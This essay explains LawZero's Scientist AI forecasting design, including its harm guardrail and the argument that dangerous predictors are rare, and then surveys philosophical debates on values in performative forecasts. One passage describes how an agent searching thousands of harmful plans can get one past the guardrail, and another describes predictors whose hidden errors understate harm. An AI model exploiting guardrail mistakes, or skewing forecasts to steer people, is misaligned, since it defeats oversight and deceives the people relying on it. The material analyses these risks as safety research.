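A forecast is consistent if the predictor would still give the same number after allowing for the effect of releasing it. Consistent forecasts are fixed points of the *estimated* response function, so if the estimate of how readers will react is wrong, the released forecast will be wrong even though it is consistent.

Such mistakes seem likely at first. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem. The training data for LawZero's first predictor will contain no examples of people reacting to that predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions change outcomes, and adding the results to the data. They also require the predictor to assume that the causes at work in the future already operated in the past. The predictor would have to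 infer how depositors will react to its forecast from how they reacted to other people's forecasts. That inference could be badly wrong if depositors trusted Scientist AI more than they had ever trusted a newspaper.

### Several consistent forecasts, or none

For the bank in the newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent. The scaffold, rather than the predictor, selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to select the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a harm its designers have named. If that harm is a bank run, the newspaper prints 10%.

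In their overview four months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested that the forecast could be chosen without regard to its consequences, for instance by picking the least committal one. For the bank that would presumably be 60%, which is closest to even odds. This seemingly neutral rule would make a run six times as likely as the rule that openly favors the depositors.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent. In the city, for example, a forecast of 50% or more triggers a hosepipe ban that cuts the chance of a water shortage from 80% to 20%. The scaffold can then release whichever forecast comes closest to meeting the condition. A forecast of 50% would be off by 30 percentage points and one of 49% by 31, so the city would publish 50% and the ban would take effect. That one-point difference in error determines whether the chance of a shortage is 20% or 80%, without anyone having considered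 whether the ban is worth it.

So the value judgement has moved from the predictor to the scaffold. This is an improvement, because a depositor or a journalist can read a written rule and object to it, which is hardly possible with a preference encoded in billions of network weights. But somebody still has to write the rule, and leaving the choice to a technical tie-break is also a decision about who bears the risk.

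### The guardrail

Before releasing anything, the scaffold checks whether the answer itself might do harm. Designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the forecast and once supposing that it withholds it. The added risk is

logit Q(H | do(release q)) − logit Q(H | do(withhold))

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that saying so would lead to serious harm, so the user gets no answer.

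The guardrail could also catch a less obvious kind of harm, which comes from the consistency condition itself. The hospital in the earlier example treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. In group A, 40% survive with treatment and 10% without, so the only consistent forecast is 10%, and with that forecast the hospital does not treat them.

Suppose the hospital would treat these patients if it had no forecast. Releasing the 10% forecast raises their chance of dying from 60% to 90%. The odds of death rise from 1.5 to 9, an increase of about 1.8 in their natural logarithm. If the designers had named patient deaths as a harm and set the threshold below 1.8, the scaffold would withhold the forecast and the hospital would treat the patients. This works only if the predictor has learned the hospital's rule.

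The comparison assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, but often it isn't. A flood warning may cause a few road accidents while saving hundreds of people from drowning, and a guardrail based only on road deaths would block it. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose each release raises the odds of some disaster by 1%, too little to trigger the guardrail. If the effects compound, a thousand releases multiply the odds by about 21,000, raising a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the risk from the whole series of releases. But checking individual answers doesn't guarantee that the series stays within that limit, so someone would have to establish this separately for each use.

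### How rare are dangerous predictors?

A guardrail that relies on the predictor doesn't help if the predictor systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the risk of H above the second limit. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

Bengio's talk introduces the argument with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, then a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Of course, AI systems win at Go all the time, but only because their developers reward them for winning. Rarity is reassuring only when training doesn't search for the rare thing. The argument therefore needs two quantities:

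chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when networks are drawn at random, as at the start of training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at any point in training.

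The proof is a few lines of algebra. The result is meaningful only if C and R are small, and the arguments for that are informal.

For R, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor used as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 separate replies to each user, or 10,000 replies in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

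That number depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A predictor with a single blind spot, say for slow emotional manipulation, could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 had the blind spot, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also require training to include plenty of questions about harm, so a broad blind spot should raise the loss and training should tend to remove it, though a narrower one might survive. They accept that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors happen to be a kind that barely raises the loss.

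The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariance, and it doesn't give a numerical value for C. Under consequence-invariance, training can favour dangerous predictors only if they happen to share some feature that training does reward.

In practice, nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small. Readers who doubt the rarity argument can rely on a simpler result: with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded use becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. However, this result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

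Even if C × R is tiny, the bound covers only hidden, coordinated errors in a single predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest errors, or hostile users who craft questions to fool the system. Most of the known damage from forecasts comes from honest errors, such as deaths after a temperature forecast that was too cool. The bound also excludes predictors that influence one another, as the two newspapers' oracles did, and assumes that nobody selected the data to push the posterior in a particular direction.

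### What LawZero has built

By December 2026, the safety case was still much more developed than the system. Bengio and colleagues' paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method. The empirical study on LawZero's research page in late November tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. It does not test a trained Scientist AI predictor.

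Work on the components has begun. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating them at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. A guardrail is a sensible first product because it can be useful without matching the best models at everything.

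A full version would be expensive, because the predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio defended the plan as practical and said it could reuse most of today's techniques and data. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions.

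### Is it really not an agent?

Some critics think the difference between a predictor and an agent depends only on how people use the outputs. For example, if someone always plays the move that a chess model rates highest, the model becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

The best reply is based on how the outputs came about. A system trained to bring about some result has to adapt its answers to how its users plan to use them. If they decide to do the opposite of what it advises, it should change its advice. A system that truthfully rates chess moves gives the same ratings either way. This reply holds up well for chess, where the rating doesn't change how good the move is. It is weaker for self-fulfilling forecasts, where the true answer depends on how people respond, so Scientist AI needs a separate rule for choosing among consistent forecasts.

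The critics are right that agency comes in degrees. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years is near the high end, and a predictor fitted to fixed records is near the low end. A training method that produces less agency may also need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may bring some of the agency back, though nobody has measured whether it does.

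Critics also objected to the version of the proposal that Bengio and others published in 2025, because they took it to mean that the system would predict as if its words had no effect, or even as if it didn't exist. It would then share the counterfactual oracle's weakness of describing a world in which nobody reads its answers. The 2026 design largely answers this objection by letting people ask the predictor about the effects of a release. Getting those answers right is still difficult in practice.

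The strongest objection is that people will build agents out of the predictor. They need only ask it which action is most likely to achieve their goal, take that action, and ask again. Bengio agrees and intends to build such agents himself. In the interview with Wiblin, he described an agent that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and said that similar mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee. Bengio and colleagues leave such agents to future work in their paper, published three months later.

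An agent would be much more likely than a person with a question to run into the predictor's errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. Someone who proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly be stopped. But an agent that tries 5,000 different harmful plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved, if the guardrail's errors are independent. The errors don't have to be coordinated or deceptive, because the agent's search can find ordinary mistakes, which the safety bound doesn't cover. In a 2025 talk, Bengio acknowledges that developers will have to design the agents, too, so that they don't exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

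## Who should make the value judgements in a forecast?

When several forecasts of a bank run would each come true if published, Scientist AI uses a written rule to choose among them. It isn't obvious that the forecaster should write that rule. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far scientists can leave such choices to other people. They began with the ordinary case, in which publishing a result doesn't change what it describes.

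### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot leave all value judgements to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

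Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Suppose that tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be enough for someone inoculating pet monkeys but not for someone inoculating children, and the scientist may not know who will use the vaccine. People rely on a general scientific law in even more varied decisions, so no single level of confidence suits every decision. Jeffrey suggested that scientists report probabilities and let others decide how to act. For the same reason, the two caterers needed to know that the chance of rain was 30%, rather than get a yes-or-no warning.

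Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and that accepting any hypothesis takes a value judgement. This argument is weak as it stands, because a person can be 30% confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about the right level of confidence. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of it for scientists who advise governments, by distinguishing private from public decisions. A forecaster may privately waver between 25% and 35%, but still has to decide what to tell the minister.

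Other philosophers think values enter earlier. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points to the choices scientists make about methods, data and interpretation when policy depends on their work. Suppose a river has flooded once in 40 years. One forecaster divides one by 40 and gets a 2.5% chance of a flood next year. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a flood and one without, and gets 2/42, or 4.8%. Both methods are respectable, but if the town should put up a barrier whenever the chance is above 3.5%, the choice between them determines whether it does.

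Forecasters also choose which outcomes to predict. Van Basshuysen and colleagues worry that pandemic models made deaths and demand for hospital beds more prominent than economic or psychological harm, simply because those were the outcomes they predicted. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of demand for beds can lead a government to neglect harms the forecast leaves out, such as loneliness.

The river forecaster could report both figures, but a large model involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report the result of every combination. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method or general rule can settle all the trade-offs. They were replying to Brian MacGillivray's defence of the ideal of value-free science in risk assessment. They are probably right that forecasters need judgement, but that doesn't mean the harm a flood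 would do should influence every choice. The forecaster could instead use whichever method has worked best on other rivers. Jeffrey's advice is therefore still a sensible aim for floods, even if nobody can follow it perfectly.

### When the evidence allows several answers

Jeffrey's advice assumes that there is a probability to report before anyone reports it. In the bank-run example, there are three candidates: 10%, 60% and 90%. More data would show more precisely how depositors respond to each number, but it wouldn't help the newspaper choose among them.

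Suppose a bank run costs depositors £50 million. If the newspaper prints a 90% chance of a run instead of 10%, depositors lose an extra 0.8 × £50 million = £40 million on average, though both forecasts are equally accurate. The caterers could combine the chance of rain with their own costs, and neither decision affected the weather. A depositor can make the same calculation and withdraw early, but can't undo the effect of the newspaper's choice on everyone else.

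The newspaper could try to follow Jeffrey by printing all three numbers. But the response function describes how depositors react to a single number, and they might react differently to a list. A headline giving the chance of a run as 10%, 60% or 90% could easily start one.

If there is only one fixed point, as in the traffic example, the evidence does determine which forecast is correct. Jeffrey's advice then settles what to publish, but not whether to publish. The forecast sends some drivers onto side roads, and the people who live there might prefer that the forecaster said nothing.

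### Influencing people on purpose

Since forecasters can't always avoid influencing events, van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging an epidemic model partly by whether it changed the epidemic for the better. We might judge a doctor in the same way, by whether a warning persuaded a patient to stop smoking. As a safeguard, they would count good influence in a model's favour only afterwards, and they say modellers shouldn't build, choose or release a model for the sake of its influence.

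Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard reject even this limited proposal. In a 2022 reply quoted by Ortmann, they write that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Social distancing has drawbacks as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is worth it. A modeller who publicises an unlikely worst case to keep people at home has made that decision for them. Winsberg and Harvard want modellers to supply explanations, predictions and projections, so that others can weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

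Ortmann calls the danger *performative paternalism*. By paternalism, Ortmann means making decisions for other people's supposed good without their consent. A modeller who does this through a forecast may cause four kinds of harm:

- The modeller conceals an attempt to change people's behaviour.
- The modeller takes on a role that belongs to someone else, such as an elected politician.
- The forecast misrepresents the epidemic.
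- The result may be one that some of the people affected don't want.

These harms don't always occur. Central banks openly use inflation forecasts to steady people's expectations, and they have a mandate to do so. Governments ask economists to design auctions that make bidders behave in particular ways. Patients generally know that their doctor wants them to be healthier. Ortmann therefore concludes that deliberate influence is not wrong in itself, and that much of what is wrong with the bad cases is deceit.

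In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen thinks the main danger is that a poor result can gain far more influence than it deserves. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Supporters of austerity used the finding to justify spending cuts around the world. Three years later, Thomas Herndon and colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the work. These flaws could do harm even if no one meant to steer policy.

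Van Basshuysen would hold scientists responsible for the quality of their forecasts and for harmful effects they could foresee. Universities, journals, the press and political institutions would share responsibility for how much influence a forecast gains. This is a reasonable way to deal with bad forecasts, but it doesn't help the newspaper choose among three equally accurate ones. For such choices, van Basshuysen suggests that scientists could follow democratically endorsed aims, or that society could license them to decide as its representatives, but doesn't choose between these two quite different answers.

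### Four ways to avoid the choice

Ortmann examines four proposals that might spare forecasters from choosing an outcome, and finds none of them sufficient.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues' safeguard is to judge a model's influence only afterwards. Ortmann objects that a purpose concerns the future, so influence can't be a model's purpose if people may consider it only in hindsight. A modeller who expects a forecast to do harm would also have to act as if they didn't know. The comparison with the doctor doesn't fit the safeguard, because a doctor warns a patient in order to change what the patient does next.

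An epidemiologist can build the public's reaction into a model by adding a term for how people will respond to the predicted number of infections. Ortmann points out that the necessary data may not exist, and that people may also react to the improved model, which would require endless further corrections. The second objection is too strong, because the corrections can end at a fixed point if there is one and the forecaster knows how people respond. A better objection, which Ortmann takes from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, is that choosing the improved model also means choosing the outcome it brings about. In the bank example, this method finds three correct forecasts but provides no way to choose which to print.

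Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, proposes a principle called *orthogonality*, under which modellers should make the same choices whatever social outcome they prefer. Ortmann replies that this requires them to ignore effects they can foresee, and that putting accuracy ahead of those effects is itself a value judgement. The newspaper could satisfy the principle by tossing a coin to choose between 10% and 90%, which would be impartial but reckless. The principle makes more sense if somebody else makes the choice, and Khosrowi wants institutions that leave political decisions to people with the authority to make them.

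Winsberg and Harvard favour publishing only projections. This works well for the doctor, whose patient alone decides whether to keep smoking, but no single depositor decides whether there will be a bank run. Suppose an economist correctly says that a run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. Ortmann suggests that publicising this could make customers so nervous that 5% would be enough, and the projection would then be wrong.

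Ortmann concludes that forecasters sometimes have to make a paternalistic choice and defend it. The main example is the *tragedy of the commons*, a model in which each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec has suggested the model may be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it see no point in cutting emissions. Other models allow cooperation to grow over time, or count benefits such as cheaper energy, and Ortmann argues the evidence doesn't settle which is best. Researchers can keep using the pessimistic model, replace it or say nothing, and each option may affect what governments do. If the model is self-fulfilling, Ortmann thinks researchers can be justified in dropping it.

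This shows that researchers may have to make a choice that affects others, but not that they are entitled to make it without telling anyone. Ortmann considers disclosure but sets it aside, partly because a long explanation of a summary's own effects doesn't belong in a summary for policymakers. But a sentence or two would often be enough. Calling all three options paternalistic also seems a stretch, since a researcher who keeps a model because it is simple isn't trying to improve anyone's well-being.

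### Exaggerating to save lives

Suppose an epidemic forecaster knows that an honest warning will prevent 1,000 deaths and an exaggerated one will prevent 1,200. If the forecaster exaggerates, people will later notice that the epidemic was milder than forecast, and some will take the next warning less seriously. If an honest warning in the next epidemic then prevents only 750 deaths instead of 1,000, the exaggeration will have led to 50 more deaths across the two epidemics.

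A 20% drop in the next warning's effectiveness would cancel the benefit of exaggerating. If the loss of trust lasts for four epidemics, a 5% drop is enough. The forecaster is unlikely to know the size of the drop in advance, since even the much larger body of research on tornado warnings has mixed findings on whether false alarms make people less careful. The exaggeration also helps and harms different people. Some of those who die in the next epidemic may not have been born when the forecaster decided to exaggerate.

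Because missing an epidemic is worse than taking unnecessary precautions, Rudner's argument supports taking precautions even when the risk is fairly low, but not exaggerating the risk. Jeffrey would have the forecaster report the risk honestly and leave the decision to others, which is possible here if there is only one correct forecast.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues would forbid the exaggeration in advance, though they might credit its good effects afterwards. That combination is awkward, because the credit could encourage other forecasters to exaggerate. Winsberg and Harvard would object that the forecaster had ignored the costs of staying at home. The exaggeration also fails Khosrowi's test, because a forecaster who thought those costs too high would have published a lower number.

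Ortmann's defence of unavoidable choices doesn't justify exaggeration either, because forecasters can avoid exaggerating even though they can't avoid influencing people. Exaggerating also risks all four harms. Van Basshuysen accepts that an exaggerated warning sometimes does more good than an accurate one, because people can be slow to react, but regards such successes as flukes.

The forecaster can instead publish the honest number and separately urge people to stay at home. SAGE's advice to close schools was such a recommendation. People who disagree with a recommendation can still trust the forecast. An exaggerated forecast doesn't give them that option, and it would lose most of its effect if they were told that the number was deliberately too high. A doctor, by contrast, can openly admit to hoping that a warning will change a patient's habits.

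### Dividing up the decision

An honest forecaster still needs to know who should choose when several forecasts would be correct, or when publishing any forecast would favour some people over others. Four arrangements divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | Who makes the main choice | What it leaves to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a projection for each policy | The government | Which policies and outcomes to include, and how people will behave under each policy |
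| Publish the forecast and the expected response to it | The forecaster, but in public view | Estimating the response, and deciding which number to emphasise |
| Let an accountable body choose among self-consistent forecasts | The accountable body | Finding all the forecasts that would be correct |
| Withhold the forecast | Whoever is authorised to withhold it | Estimating what will happen if nobody publishes anything |

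Projections are the best choice when one decision-maker controls the condition, as a government does when it decides whether to close schools. The forecaster still influences the decision by choosing which projections to report. If a government can adopt or reject each of ten measures, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a minister will probably look at five or six. If the forecaster leaves out the cheapest effective combination, the government is much less likely to choose it.

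Disclosing the expected response helps protect trust. In the simulated epidemic from earlier, the forecaster could announce that 67% of people would be ill at the peak if nobody reacted, but that the forecast is 59% because people will probably be more careful. If the peak is 59%, people have little reason to think the forecaster got it wrong. But the 59% was calculated for people who saw only that number. If the 67% frightens them into being even more careful, the forecast will be too high. The forecaster therefore needs to know how people respond to the whole announcement, including whichever number newspapers put in the headline.

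De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, favour something close to the third arrangement for machine-learning systems in public institutions. Technical staff should set out the options and their consequences, and "stakeholders" should choose between them and revisit the choice regularly, because using the system changes the people and institutions it was built to predict. One of their examples is a prosecutor's office that uses scores to decide which cases to prioritise. The prosecutors have a stake in those scores, but so do victims and the people accused. If "stakeholder" means only the office that uses the system, the arrangement leaves out many of the people the system affects most.

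For the bank, a public deposit insurer could adopt a rule in advance that whenever several forecasts would be correct, the forecaster publishes the one that leads to the fewest runs. This is like the audited rule in Scientist AI, except that a public body would write it and answer for it. A general rule also avoids a public debate about one particular bank, which might frighten depositors. Because the insurer may choose only among self-consistent forecasts, it can't order the forecaster to announce that every bank is safe.

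This kind of influence needn't reduce trust the way exaggeration does. If depositors respond as expected, people will find the forecasts accurate, even if they know the rule. But the forecaster has considerable power. If the forecaster overlooks the 10% forecast, the insurer will see only 60% and 90%, and will choose 60%, believing that this protects depositors. The insurer could reduce this risk by asking a second forecaster to look for other candidate forecasts.

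Ortmann points out that withholding a forecast can affect events too. If the chance of a run is 65% when the newspaper prints nothing, staying silent would lead to 55 more runs per 100 such banks than printing a forecast of 10%. If the newspaper stays silent only about banks in trouble, depositors will learn to treat its silence as a warning, so it would have to withhold some forecasts about sound banks as well. It also can't stop others from publishing. Van Basshuysen notes that other researchers can in principle reproduce a prediction that its author wanted to keep private.
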